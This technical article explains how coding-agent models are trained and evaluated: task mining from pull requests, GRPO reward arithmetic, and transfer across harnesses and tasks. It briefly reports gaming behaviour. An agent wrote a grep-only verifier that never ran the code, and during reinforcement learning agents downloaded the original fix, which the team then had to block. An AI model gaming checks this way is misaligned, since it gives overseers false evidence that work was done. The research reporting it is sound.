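DeepSeek makes this argument about the minor jobs a chatbot does before it answers, such as deciding whether to search the web. Developers usually give these jobs to a separate small model. The V4 paper argues that the small model has to process the whole conversation again and that engineers have to maintain it, so DeepSeek trained the main model to do these jobs instead. DeepSeek doesn't give the same reasoning for coding, but the economics are similar.

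Putting coding into one general model saves money on serving, not training. DeepSeek already trains a coding specialist, then pays again to distil it into the general model. Publishing the specialist as a separate product would avoid the cost of distillation.

Cost also explains why small coding models still exist. Someone who runs a model on one workstation has no other users to share it with, and may give up some general ability to get better code from limited memory. Devstral Small 2, North Mini Code and Laguna XS.2 all suit that user. Separate coding models may therefore last longest among small models, although Kimi K2.7 Code, a large model, is an exception.

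Commercial pressure explains why developers emphasize coding, but not why they put it into a general model. Coding agents earn money, which gives developers a reason to put software benchmarks at the top of an announcement, as the GLM-5 team did. But a company can advertise coding just as easily with a separate model that has "Code" in its name.

### Why a merged model is weak evidence about a dedicated one

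DeepSeek's coding specialist would probably count as a coding-agent variant if the company released it. So whether outsiders see a narrow coding model or a general one depends partly on which checkpoint a developer publishes, since the developer may have a narrow model it hasn't released.

The merged models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 practised web search, tool use and conversation directly, so we can't conclude from them that Devstral must be a general agent too. DeepSeek says its V3.2 tool-use results show generalisation, because the environments and tools in those benchmarks did not occur in its reinforcement learning. That is evidence that practice with many tools carries over to unfamiliar ones, but not that practice with repositories alone would have the same effect. DeepSeek's comparison with V3.2-Exp suggests it would not.

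The merged models show that the same weights can support both strong coding and broad competence. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash handles everyday programming and office workflows, and that it matches leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The company concedes that the model trails much larger ones on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it says many tasks require expert scientific knowledge. The model is weaker there because its scientific knowledge is limited, and more practice at operating a terminal may not fix that.

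### DeepSeek's own agent software

A developer can still specialise the harness when the weights are general. DeepSeek began to do this in 2026. The Decoder's *Deepseek wants to take on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex* reported that the company was hiring for a new team in Beijing that would build a coding agent and work closely with its model researchers.

There was a technical reason to do so as well as a commercial one. DeepSeek's V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning across a series of tool calls but discards it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, including Terminus and Roo Code, send tool results as user messages. In those harnesses, the model can lose its reasoning after every step, and DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning mode off. A developer with its own harness can avoid such mismatches.

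DeepSeek Harness came out on 13 August 2026, the same day as the full release of V4-Pro, according to the newsletter article *The Dark Horse Platform*. InfoCity's *Конструктор для ИИ-агентов* (2026) describes an early version for developers under the MIT licence, in which every component is a replaceable plug-in. The standard mode is a programming agent that plans, searches the web, edits files and runs commands. In a second mode, the model saves tokens by writing short programs that combine several tool calls. A third lets users assemble their own agents. A fourth offers only a command line and a text editor, for testing models under fixed conditions.

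*The Dark Horse Platform* reports that users can connect the software to models from developers other than DeepSeek, including Anthropic. It also reports that DeepSeek had already used the minimal mode to produce the agent scores it published for V4-Flash in July.

On 31 October the Harness team announced a more autonomous prototype, Super-agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can monitor developers' group chats and propose fixes without a request. According to its manual, the aim is to "take as little human attention as possible, and give as much value as possible". With most coding agents a person still chooses the task, but Super-agent can choose some tasks itself.

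The prototype acts only after the development team gives explicit permission, the Russian business site Инк reports. A continuously running component receives events from a code repository or a workplace messaging service and distributes the work among several models running in parallel. DeepSeek calls the prototype a research project and acknowledges that some of the functions it describes do not exist yet. The company has published no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the prototype's unrequested suggestions are good.

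## How is a model trained to act as a coding agent?

To train a coding agent, a developer needs many software tasks that a computer can grade, and a way to update the model's weights using attempts at those tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* covers both in much more detail than Mistral gave for Devstral 2 or Moonshot for Kimi K2.7 Code, so Qwen3-Coder-Next is the main example here.

### How a pull request becomes a task

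On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. Many pull requests fix a problem from a linked issue and add tests to show that the fix works. Such a pull request contains most of what a training exercise needs: a description of the problem, the code before the change, a working solution, and tests that can check other solutions.

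The hard part is getting the old code to run. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team automated this. A language model first splits the changes in each pull request into a fix patch, which changes the program, and a test patch, which changes the tests. The team discards any pull request without tests. An agent then adds the new tests to the buggy code and tries to make the project work inside a Docker container, an isolated package that holds a program with everything it depends on and starts in the same state each time.

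The agent also has to write the verifier, a short script that runs the relevant tests and returns a code for pass or fail. Two commands let the agent switch the project between its buggy and fixed states. The team accepts a script only if it reports a failure on the buggy code and a pass on the fixed code. Otherwise the agent sees the result and tries again. Repeated attempts raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

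A script can tell the two states apart and still be useless as a verifier. For a bug in one Scala program, the agent's script searched the source files for certain code with the text-search command `grep` and never ran the program. Such a script would reject a correct fix written differently and accept a broken one that contained the expected text. A language model therefore inspects each script while the agent is still working and rejects any that only search text. On 320 test pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that separated the two states 85% of the time, and did so without a shortcut 78% of the time.

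The team started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. It removed those with very large changes or no tests and favoured those with a linked issue, which left about a million candidates. The agent succeeded on roughly three quarters of them. The team then added some pull requests without an issue, using their titles and descriptions as the problem statement. The total came to 807,693 tasks from almost 53,000 repositories. A quarter are in Python, and most of the rest are in JavaScript or TypeScript, Go, Java and Rust.

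Some of these tasks are faulty. Chen and colleagues found vague descriptions, containers that did not match the task, and tests that checked something other than the described task. OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen team built another agent to find bad tasks, but it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so many faults probably remain. A bad test harms training by penalizing the model for a correct solution.

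### How inserted bugs add more tasks

Once a project runs in a container, a developer can reuse it by breaking the code in a different way each time. SWE-smith, an earlier collection of training tasks, mass-produced bugs this way from a limited set of containers, according to *MEnvAgent* (2026). The Qwen team applied the method to the projects in SWE-smith and several similar collections.

Language models introduced some of the bugs by rewriting or altering functions. Fixed rules produced just over half, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a comparison. The team kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail and undoing the change made the test pass again. A model then wrote an issue describing the bug. The team also removed the test files that exposed the bug, so the trained model could not work backwards from them.

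Inserting bugs produced 851,898 tasks, slightly more than the pull requests did, but from only 5,019 repositories. That is an average of about 170 tasks per repository, compared with 15 in the pull-request collection. The Qwen team says these tasks cover more than nine programming languages, but about 98% come from the Python collections, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests.

### Mid-training on repositories and trajectories

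Qwen3-Coder-Next started from the pretrained base of Qwen3-Next, and its mid-training used trillions of tokens. About 600 billion of them came from whole repositories, which the Qwen team found more useful than separate files. To fit these long inputs, the team raised the maximum input length from 32,768 tokens to 262,144. The training data also covered 370 programming languages, up from 92 for the older Qwen2.5-Coder.

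Pull requests appear at this stage too, but only as text. Each example has a problem description, the files to change, some other files from the repository, and the developers' edit, which the model learns to predict. The extra files make the exercise more realistic, because a programmer looking for a bug also reads a lot of irrelevant code. The code doesn't have to run, so these examples need no container.

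The mixture also includes complete trajectories. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, the team's earlier and larger model, generated them by attempting the synthetic tasks in six harnesses: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. The team discarded attempts that failed, stopped without a proper ending, or contained malformed tool calls. The new model learns to predict the text of the remaining attempts, which teaches it what a competent agent typically does next, for example after a test fails. More of this training improved results in the harness used for training, but little of the gain carried over to other harnesses.

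Long trajectories also caused a problem because training programs usually join documents into one stream and cut it into pieces of equal length. In one of the team's experiments, this split 30% of the documents. Splitting does the most damage to trajectories because a harness usually lists its tools, and the format for calling them, only at the beginning, so a model that receives the second half sees tool calls without the instructions that explain them. The team instead fitted whole documents together and split only those longer than the input limit. In a test of writing fixes, the share of empty answers fell from 39% to 25%.

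The older model also cleaned up web pages for the training mixture, removing advertisements and leftover formatting. This raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of writing short functions, from 54.4% to 63.1%. Qwen3-Coder-Next was therefore trained on example trajectories and much cleaned web text produced by its predecessor.

### Fine-tuning and the four specialists

The Qwen team next used supervised fine-tuning on its own collection of high-quality answers, trajectories it had verified by running them, and questions based on technical documentation. An agent acted as a user and tried out the code or commands in each proposed answer, and the team dropped answers that did not work. A separate model compared answers in pairs for accuracy, usefulness and style. The fine-tuning taught the model to write clearly and anticipate follow-up questions as well as to produce working code.

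The team then trained four specialists from the same starting model.

The web development specialist learned from examples of websites and interfaces. The team opened each example in a browser, and a model that can read images checked the layout from screenshots. Another model chose things to click or fill in, and the image model compared the page before and after each action. The team removed examples with broken pages. Qwen3-Coder-Next itself can't see pages this way, and the team lists interface work among its weaknesses.

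The team trained the user experience specialist to work in different coding programs, or harnesses. These often require different formats for tool calls, and a model that has learned only one format may produce commands that another harness can't read. The team used 21 formats, including its own tag-based one, which is similar to the GLM team's.

The third specialist answered single questions without an environment to explore. The team trained it with reinforcement learning on programming contests and on more ordinary work such as calling libraries, handling data formats and repairing security flaws. All these problems needed tests, and the team had no people to write them, so its models wrote several candidate tests and several independent solutions for each problem. The team kept the tests on which most of the solutions agreed. This is cheap, but if most of the solutions share a misunderstanding,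 it can end up in the test.

The Qwen team trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning on the tasks made from pull requests and inserted bugs, having it work in full repositories over many turns. It is the only one of the four specialists that the team describes as learning from its own long attempts in an environment.

Finally, the team distilled all four specialists into the fine-tuned model, so that users would not need to choose one for each request. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* does not describe the method, so it is unclear whether the model copied the specialists' answers or, as in DeepSeek-V4, matched their probabilities while making its own attempts.

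### Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at one bug

A verifier says only whether an attempt passed. To learn from that, a model needs something to compare the result with. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. The Qwen team does not name its algorithm, but GRPO shows how this kind of training works. *FIPO* (2026) gives the formula for an attempt's "advantage":

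$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give different values:

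| Passes out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason to choose tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The Qwen team estimated how often the model passed each task, then removed those that were too easy and those where the failures looked like noise.

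GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If the model wastes ten turns on the wrong file and then fixes the bug, training reinforces the wasted turns along with the useful ones. If an attempt fails, training makes even a sensible search in it less likely. The method works because, over thousands of attempts, useful steps occur more often in successes than in failures.

The Qwen team added two penalties to make the signal more precise. An attempt that exceeds the maximum number of turns loses part of its reward, which discourages the model from continuing without finishing. If the training program subtracts this penalty before comparing the attempts, the model may learn even from eight failed attempts, because those that stopped in time score higher than those that ran on. The second penalty, for malformed tool calls, affects only the tokens in the faulty call, so the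 model gets specific feedback on that mistake even if the rest of the attempt went well. The team also had to block commands that agents had started using to download the original fix.

The software engineering specialist's average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. The Qwen team describes this as a long-horizon ability that emerged without direct instruction. Longer attempts can include more searching and testing, but turn count alone does not measure skill. The team says Qwen3-Coder-Next may need more turns than leading closed models to solve some complex tasks.

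### What an open recipe adds

The Qwen team published its weights and a description of its methods, but outsiders can't rerun the training without the data. The OpenThoughts-Agent team released all of its data, software, experimental results and models. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report more than 100 experiments in which they changed one part of the recipe at a time, so readers can see which choices matter.

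Most of the experiments followed the same procedure. A teacher model produced 10,000 trajectories, Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned the small general model Qwen3-8B on them, and they tested the result on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two sets of command-line tasks. Some of the most informative comparisons were:

| What changed | Version | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
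|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | SWE-smith (inserted bugs) | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| | Super User (questions about using computers) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| | AgentTuning-OS (the weakest of 95 sources) | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mixture | Best source alone | 30.7% | 4.5% |
| | Best four sources | 29.3% | 8.2% |
| Teacher | GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Choice of trajectories, equal token count | Random | 19.3% | 7.1% |
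| | At least five turns | 24.7% | 10.9% |

The source of the tasks made the biggest difference. Training on inserted bugs gave the best results on bug-fixing, and training on human questions about ordinary computer problems gave the best results on the command line. Combining four sources lowered the bug-fixing score only slightly and nearly doubled the command-line score. Artificial bugs were also good substitutes for real ones. Models trained on SWE-smith, which uses artificial bugs, scored five points higher on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on SWE-Gym, which uses real GitHub issues.

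GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest benchmark scores of the five teacher models, but its student did worst. The students of GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 performed about equally well.

Longer trajectories were better training data than shorter ones, even with the same total number of tokens. A one-step solution contains no example of reading an error message and trying something else. The five-turn filter does not check whether the attempt succeeded, which suggests that student models learn from the way an agent works as well as from its final answer.

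To make a larger dataset, Raoof and colleagues first collected more attempts at the same tasks, but scores stopped improving between about 32,000 and 100,000 attempts. They then took the smallest of their four sources, 997 questions about the cryptocurrency platform Tezos, and had a model rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions. Scores began rising again, although rewriting had made no reliable difference in the smaller experiments. New wording seems to become useful once the model being trained has seen the original questions many times.

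The final dataset had 100,000 trajectories. Training on it raised Qwen3-32B's score on the full SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%. The trained model averaged 44.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the previous best model with open training data and a base from the same generation. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores about 71% on SWE-bench Verified, but we can't tell how much of the 17-point gap comes from data because the base models and training methods also differ.

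Raoof and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but only on the 8-billion-parameter model. The model attempted each task eight times, as in the example above, and they trained it with a close variant of GRPO that compares each attempt with the others at the same task.

Reinforcement learning worked only after fine-tuning by imitation. Applying it directly to Qwen3-8B raised the average score on the three test sets from 2.7% to 3.6%. Applying it after fine-tuning raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. This fits how group comparison works, because there are almost no successes to reinforce when a model almost never succeeds.

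The pymethods2test problem set worked best for reinforcement learning, even though it had ranked 85th out of 95 as a source of trajectories to imitate. Its contest-style problems each ask for one Python function, typically about 20 lines long, with no repository to search. SWE-smith ranked first for imitation but sixth out of eight for reinforcement learning, perhaps because the starting model had already trained on SWE-smith tasks and had less left to learn from them.

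Raoof and colleagues chose the best of eight sources partly by its performance on the same 100 bug-fixing tasks where it gained 12 points. On all 500 tasks, they reported a gain of 5.4 points. Repeated runs differed by about two points on average, so the improvement is probably real, but 5.4 points is the better estimate of its size.

### Which parts teach code and which teach habits?

The model gets most of its knowledge of code from pretraining and from the repositories in mid-training, which cover the syntax of hundreds of languages, the functions in popular libraries, and the usual ways of organising a project. Single-question reinforcement learning makes it better at solving programming problems. Qwen3-Coder-Next has a Codeforces rating of 2100, compared with 1875 for its general counterpart, Qwen3-Next.

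Trajectories and agentic reinforcement learning teach a model how to work by having it practise the whole loop of searching, editing, testing and recovering from errors. This training overlaps with training that teaches code. Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, trains its coding model in four stages. Its Kwaipilot Team says in the *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) that the first stage, mid-training, already strengthens planning and reflection. This stage combines real software data with synthetic trajectories, so a developer can't treat learning code and learning working habits as separate stages.

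OpenThoughts-Agent offers a way to separate them, because one of its tests depends mostly on writing code. Aider Polyglot has difficult programming exercises in six languages, with little need to explore a large project. Raoof and colleagues report these scores before and after they trained Qwen3-32B on their trajectories:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | Solves programming exercises | 28.9% | 32.4% |
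| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs repositories | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Works at the command line | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | Answers questions from company filings | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| MedAgentBench | Works with medical records | 6.8% | 47.8% |

The model became only slightly better at programming exercises but much better at tasks that require many steps. Fine-tuning taught it how to act on what it already knew. The training tasks were software bugs and questions about Linux and Tezos, so the model probably didn't learn much about medicine or finance from them.

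Some of what it learned may be basic. A model scores badly if it can't write commands in the format the harness expects or doesn't indicate that it has finished. Raoof and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen3-8B performs poorly in their harness before training. Correcting such mistakes would raise scores on every benchmark that uses similar commands, without making the model better at planning. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from this and how much from better searching and recovery.

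The 8-billion-parameter model gives more direct evidence of changed habits. After reinforcement learning on single Python functions, it made 31% more tool calls when repairing repositories and used self-correcting phrases 81% more often. On 100 bug-fixing tasks, it solved 18 that it had failed before the training and failed one that it had solved. The practice problems probably helped by rewarding persistence, which is also useful in repositories. They could not have taught the model where to look in a repository, because they had none to explore.

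Training can also make a model too persistent. Later in the same run, the model wrote longer and longer reasoning while making fewer useful tool calls. About 80% of its attempts ran out of time, and its average reward fell from a peak of 0.51 to about 0.14. Raoof and colleagues used a version saved before this happened. They gave timed-out attempts a reward of zero, the same as wrong answers, whereas Qwen's penalty gives an unfinished attempt a lower reward than an ordinary failure. That penalty might have helped here, but nobody has tested it on this run.

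The tasks also determine which habits the agent learns. When Raoof and colleagues used the same method with freelance-style jobs graded by a language model, the trained model took 11% fewer turns, made 8% fewer tool calls, and corrected itself 59% less often, while its reward still rose steadily. Before training, it had often repeated faulty commands in loops, and it learned to work more directly. The examples they quote from this model are finance questions, not repository repairs, so part of the contrast may come from the test tasks. Even so, reinforcement learning does not always make an agent more thorough, because it strengthens whatever earns reward on the practice tasks, which was exploration in one case and brevity in the other.

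## Does training on one harness or coding task carry over to others?

Developers train a coding model in particular harnesses and on particular kinds of task, but its users may choose others. A new harness changes the commands the model has to write and the tools it can call, while a new task changes what it has to achieve with them. Either change can remove much of the benefit of the model's training.

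### Moving to another harness

Mid-training on agent trajectories helped Qwen3-Coder-Next mostly in the harness that had produced them. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, training on OpenHands trajectories carried over poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent trajectories carried over moderately well to OpenHands. The report attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialised for software tasks. A model trained on its trajectories presumably picks up habits that suit OpenHands' tools and few others.

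Researchers outside Qwen have found worse transfer between harnesses. *Orchard* (2026) compares three open coding agents in several harnesses. Scale-SWE produced invalid output in every harness except its own, so it had no success rate to measure there. OpenSWE-32B still worked in other harnesses but solved fewer problems. Orchard's own model was more robust, but it lost a substantial part of its score in Kimi-CLI, a harness that none of the three had used in training.

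A failure like Scale-SWE's is weak evidence about whether the model can program, because even a model that diagnoses the bug correctly will fail if the harness can't parse its commands.

The Qwen team built a test for this problem. It gives a model the instructions and tool descriptions of a coding harness and checks whether the model writes its tool calls in exactly the required form. The test covers five harnesses. These are some of the results:

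| Model | Lowest score in a harness | Highest score in a harness | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |

GLM-4.7 followed the format perfectly in one harness and never in another, though it is a capable programmer. In SWE-agent, it solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

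The test is Qwen's own, and the team used feedback from its in-house benchmarks to improve Qwen3-Coder-Next, which gave it an advantage over its competitors. The test also checks only the form of a tool call, not whether the call was a good idea. Still, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, so the test is hard to dismiss as a showcase for Qwen. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a general model, so a model doesn't need to specialise in coding to have this kind of flexibility.

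Varied training seems to make skills carry over to other harnesses and coding tasks. The Qwen team varied the number of tool-call formats in the training data while keeping the amount of data and the training procedure the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats. A model trained on only one format can memorise it, but a model trained on JSON, tags and Python-style function calls has to use the instructions to determine which applies.

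The format can also affect scores on complete tasks. The Qwen team ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two versions of the Terminus harness, one using JSON and the other XML. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.4% with JSON and 38.8% with XML, while GLM-4.7 scored 37.1% with JSON and 44.9% with XML. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Kimi's gap is about nine tasks, and some of that may be luck.

### Practice in several harnesses

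Harnesses also differ in which tools they offer, how they manage long histories and whether they let a model delegate work to copies of itself. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) measures fairly directly how much training in one harness helps in others. It trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same tasks, one only in a harness called ZeroClaw and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. On the ClawEval benchmark, the copy trained only in ZeroClaw improved on the original model by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex. The copy trained in all three improved by 9.5 and 20.3 points.

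Training in a different harness produced about a third of the available gain in OpenClaw and less than a quarter in Codex. Even in ZeroClaw, the copy of the model trained on a mix of harnesses beat the copy trained only there.

*Harness-S* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. The model's gains from reinforcement learning persisted in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in the harness used for training.

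Poolside runs reinforcement learning inside its own harness, but its earlier training data includes trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Poolside says this variety improved generalisation in its internal evaluations, but gives no figures.

### Which coding tasks prepare a model for others?

Most training sets for coding agents consist of bug reports to resolve, but programmers also ask agents to write tests, explain code and build new components. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *HYBRID-GYM* whether a model could learn the parts shared by all these tasks from simpler exercises.

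They first sorted the actions of a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by purpose. Exploring the repository made up 49% of its actions when fixing bugs, 40% when writing tests and 27% when building a library. The agent used much the same search commands for all three tasks. Exploring, reasoning and editing together made up roughly 70% of the work. None of them requires a working installation of the project, which is the expensive part of making training tasks.

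Xie and colleagues therefore designed four exercises that avoid the installation:

- Find a function from a description that omits its name, and write its documentation in the file.
- Find the code responsible for a reported issue, and leave a comment there with a plan for fixing it.
- Find every function or class that a given function calls, and mark each with a comment.
- Write the missing body of a function.

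Stronger models attempted these exercises, and Xie and colleagues kept 4,470 successful trajectories from 762 repositories. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the era of code completion, on these trajectories and tested it on three kinds of work absent from the training. The table compares the results with those from training on three existing collections of bug-fixing trajectories.

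| Training data | Trajectories | Repositories | Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 11 | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 10 | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 128 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 762 | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

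Hybrid-Gym raised the three scores by 25.4, 7.9 and 5.1 points, even though none of its exercises requires fixing a bug, writing a new test or building a whole library. Training on two of the bug-fixing collections made the model worse at writing tests than it was with no agent training. This is the clearest case here of training on one kind of task making a model worse at another.

Bug-fixing may not fully explain that decline. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym each draw on about ten repositories. SWE-smith also consists of bug-fixing, but it draws on 128 repositories, and training on it slightly improved test-writing. Xie and colleagues tested variety separately and found that 500 function-finding trajectories from 500 repositories worked better than the same number from seven. Using the same repositories as the benchmark gave no advantage, which suggests that the model was learning how to search a project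 rather than the contents of particular ones.

Training on SWE-smith still produced the best bug-fixing model, which scored almost eight points higher than the one trained on Hybrid-Gym. Training directly on bug fixing remains the better choice for a developer who only wants a model to fix bugs.

Some of the skills that carried over are quite basic. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row in about 29% of its bug-fixing attempts. Afterwards it did so in under 2%. It also edited the correct file in 75% of attempts, up from 46%. Avoiding loops and finding the right file help with any task in a repository. A newer model that already does both would gain less from these exercises.

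### Exercises that did not transfer

Xie and colleagues also looked for cases where training fails to carry over, using 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems, which is enough to detect large effects but not small differences.

In a variant of the function-finding exercise, the model gave its plan in a message and did not edit any files. It still had to search the repository and reason about the code, but its bug-fixing score collapsed. Bug-fixing ends with an edit to a file, and the model was no longer practising that step.

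Training on programming puzzles also failed to carry over, because the model learned nothing from them about finding its way around a project. Xie and colleagues placed problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained coding questions, inside dummy repositories so that the model used the same harness and tools as before. Even training it to write documentation for a given function in a real repository prepared it better.

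This seems to contradict the OpenThoughts-Agent experiment, in which reinforcement learning worked best on single Python functions and improved repository repair. The results probably differ because the models had different abilities beforehand. Raoof and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on agent trajectories, so it could explore a repository, and training on the functions made it more persistent. Qwen2.5-Coder had no such fine-tuning.

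Renaming a function without having to update the code that uses it was too easy to teach much. Exercises that required more decisions generally helped more.

Training on successful solutions to a good exercise can also harm the student model. Trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini often put the reasoning in one turn and the tool call in the next. A student trained on them learned to produce turns that contained only reasoning, and it stopped calling tools. The trajectories became useful when Xie and colleagues joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it.

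All of these experiments used OpenHands, and all three benchmarks require changes to a repository's code. They therefore show only that skills can transfer between similar coding tasks in the same harness.

### From software repositories to the terminal

Terminal-Bench is somewhat further from repository work, because many of its tasks are not software engineering. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on software repositories improves performance on Terminal-Bench.

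Wu and colleagues recover training environments from old trajectories. A program replays the recorded file operations to restore the files as they were before the agent changed them. Another agent fills in what is missing, and a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solves the task again. They collected about 10,300 such solutions from software repositories and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on them. The model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%.

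The three-point gain is modest, but it is averaged over six runs in each of two harnesses, and the score rose in both. Training on 35,800 solutions to terminal tasks, generated in the same way, raised the average to 52.1%. Training on the software solutions produced more than half of that improvement with less than a third as many examples.

The gain may not come entirely from the subject of the tasks. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, scores 74.5% on the same benchmark, so the student could have picked up good general habits from it on almost any task. The choice of teacher matters here. When Wu and colleagues trained the student on the original terminal trajectories, recorded from a mixture of agents, its score fell to 36.7%, well below its starting score. They did not test whether terminal practice helps with repositories.

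Their student's gains also carried over to another harness. The teacher worked in Claude Code, but training on software tasks improved the student slightly more in Terminus 2 (3.2 points) than in Claude Code (2.8 points). Training on their full terminal dataset improved it by 11.9 points in Terminus 2 and 10.4 points in Claude Code.

The most likely explanation for the contrast with Qwen3-Coder-Next is that the two models had different starting points. Qwen3.5-27B was a finished model that already performed about equally well in both harnesses, so training could improve its work without teaching it a new interface. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training started from a base model that still had to learn how to use tools, and it learned them as they appeared in the harness used for training.

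### Surge AI's experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code

Most of the models above are small or old. In October 2026, the data company Surge AI published *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, an experiment on Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot's trillion-parameter coding model. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) briefly trained the model further with reinforcement learning and tested it on six benchmarks that differ from the training in various ways.

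The course had 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000, the model had to make a specific change to a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce a result at the command line. The model went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each, in a harness that offers only a shell. Mehta and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a comparatively small set of additional weights.

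What distinguishes the tasks is the detail of their specifications. Each lists requirements that hidden tests can check one by one, and the repository tasks also state what must stay the same. The reward for an attempt uses both kinds of test:

$$R = g \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of checks of the requested behaviour, and $c$ is the number the attempt passes. The factor $g$ is 1 if the attempt passes every test of existing behaviour, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and all the existing tests gets a reward of 3/12, or 0.25. One that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 existing tests gets 0. The terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is the fraction of checks passed.

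Partial credit is useful because, in group-relative training, a model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task and makes eight attempts, the chance that all of them fail is $0.9^8$, or 43%, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal. At a 5% chance of success, this happens 66% of the time. The hardest tasks, from which the model has most to learn, therefore provide no signal most often.

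In another example, none of eight attempts completes a task with 12 checks. Three pass nine checks and earn a reward of 0.75, four pass six and earn 0.5, and one passes 11 but breaks an existing feature and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the advantages are about +0.94, −0.13 and −2.29 respectively. Training on this group now favours more complete work and strongly discourages damage to existing code, whereas the group would have provided no training signal if only complete solutions earned a reward.

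### Results on six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | 95% confidence interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% (public score) | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% (public score) | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
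| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

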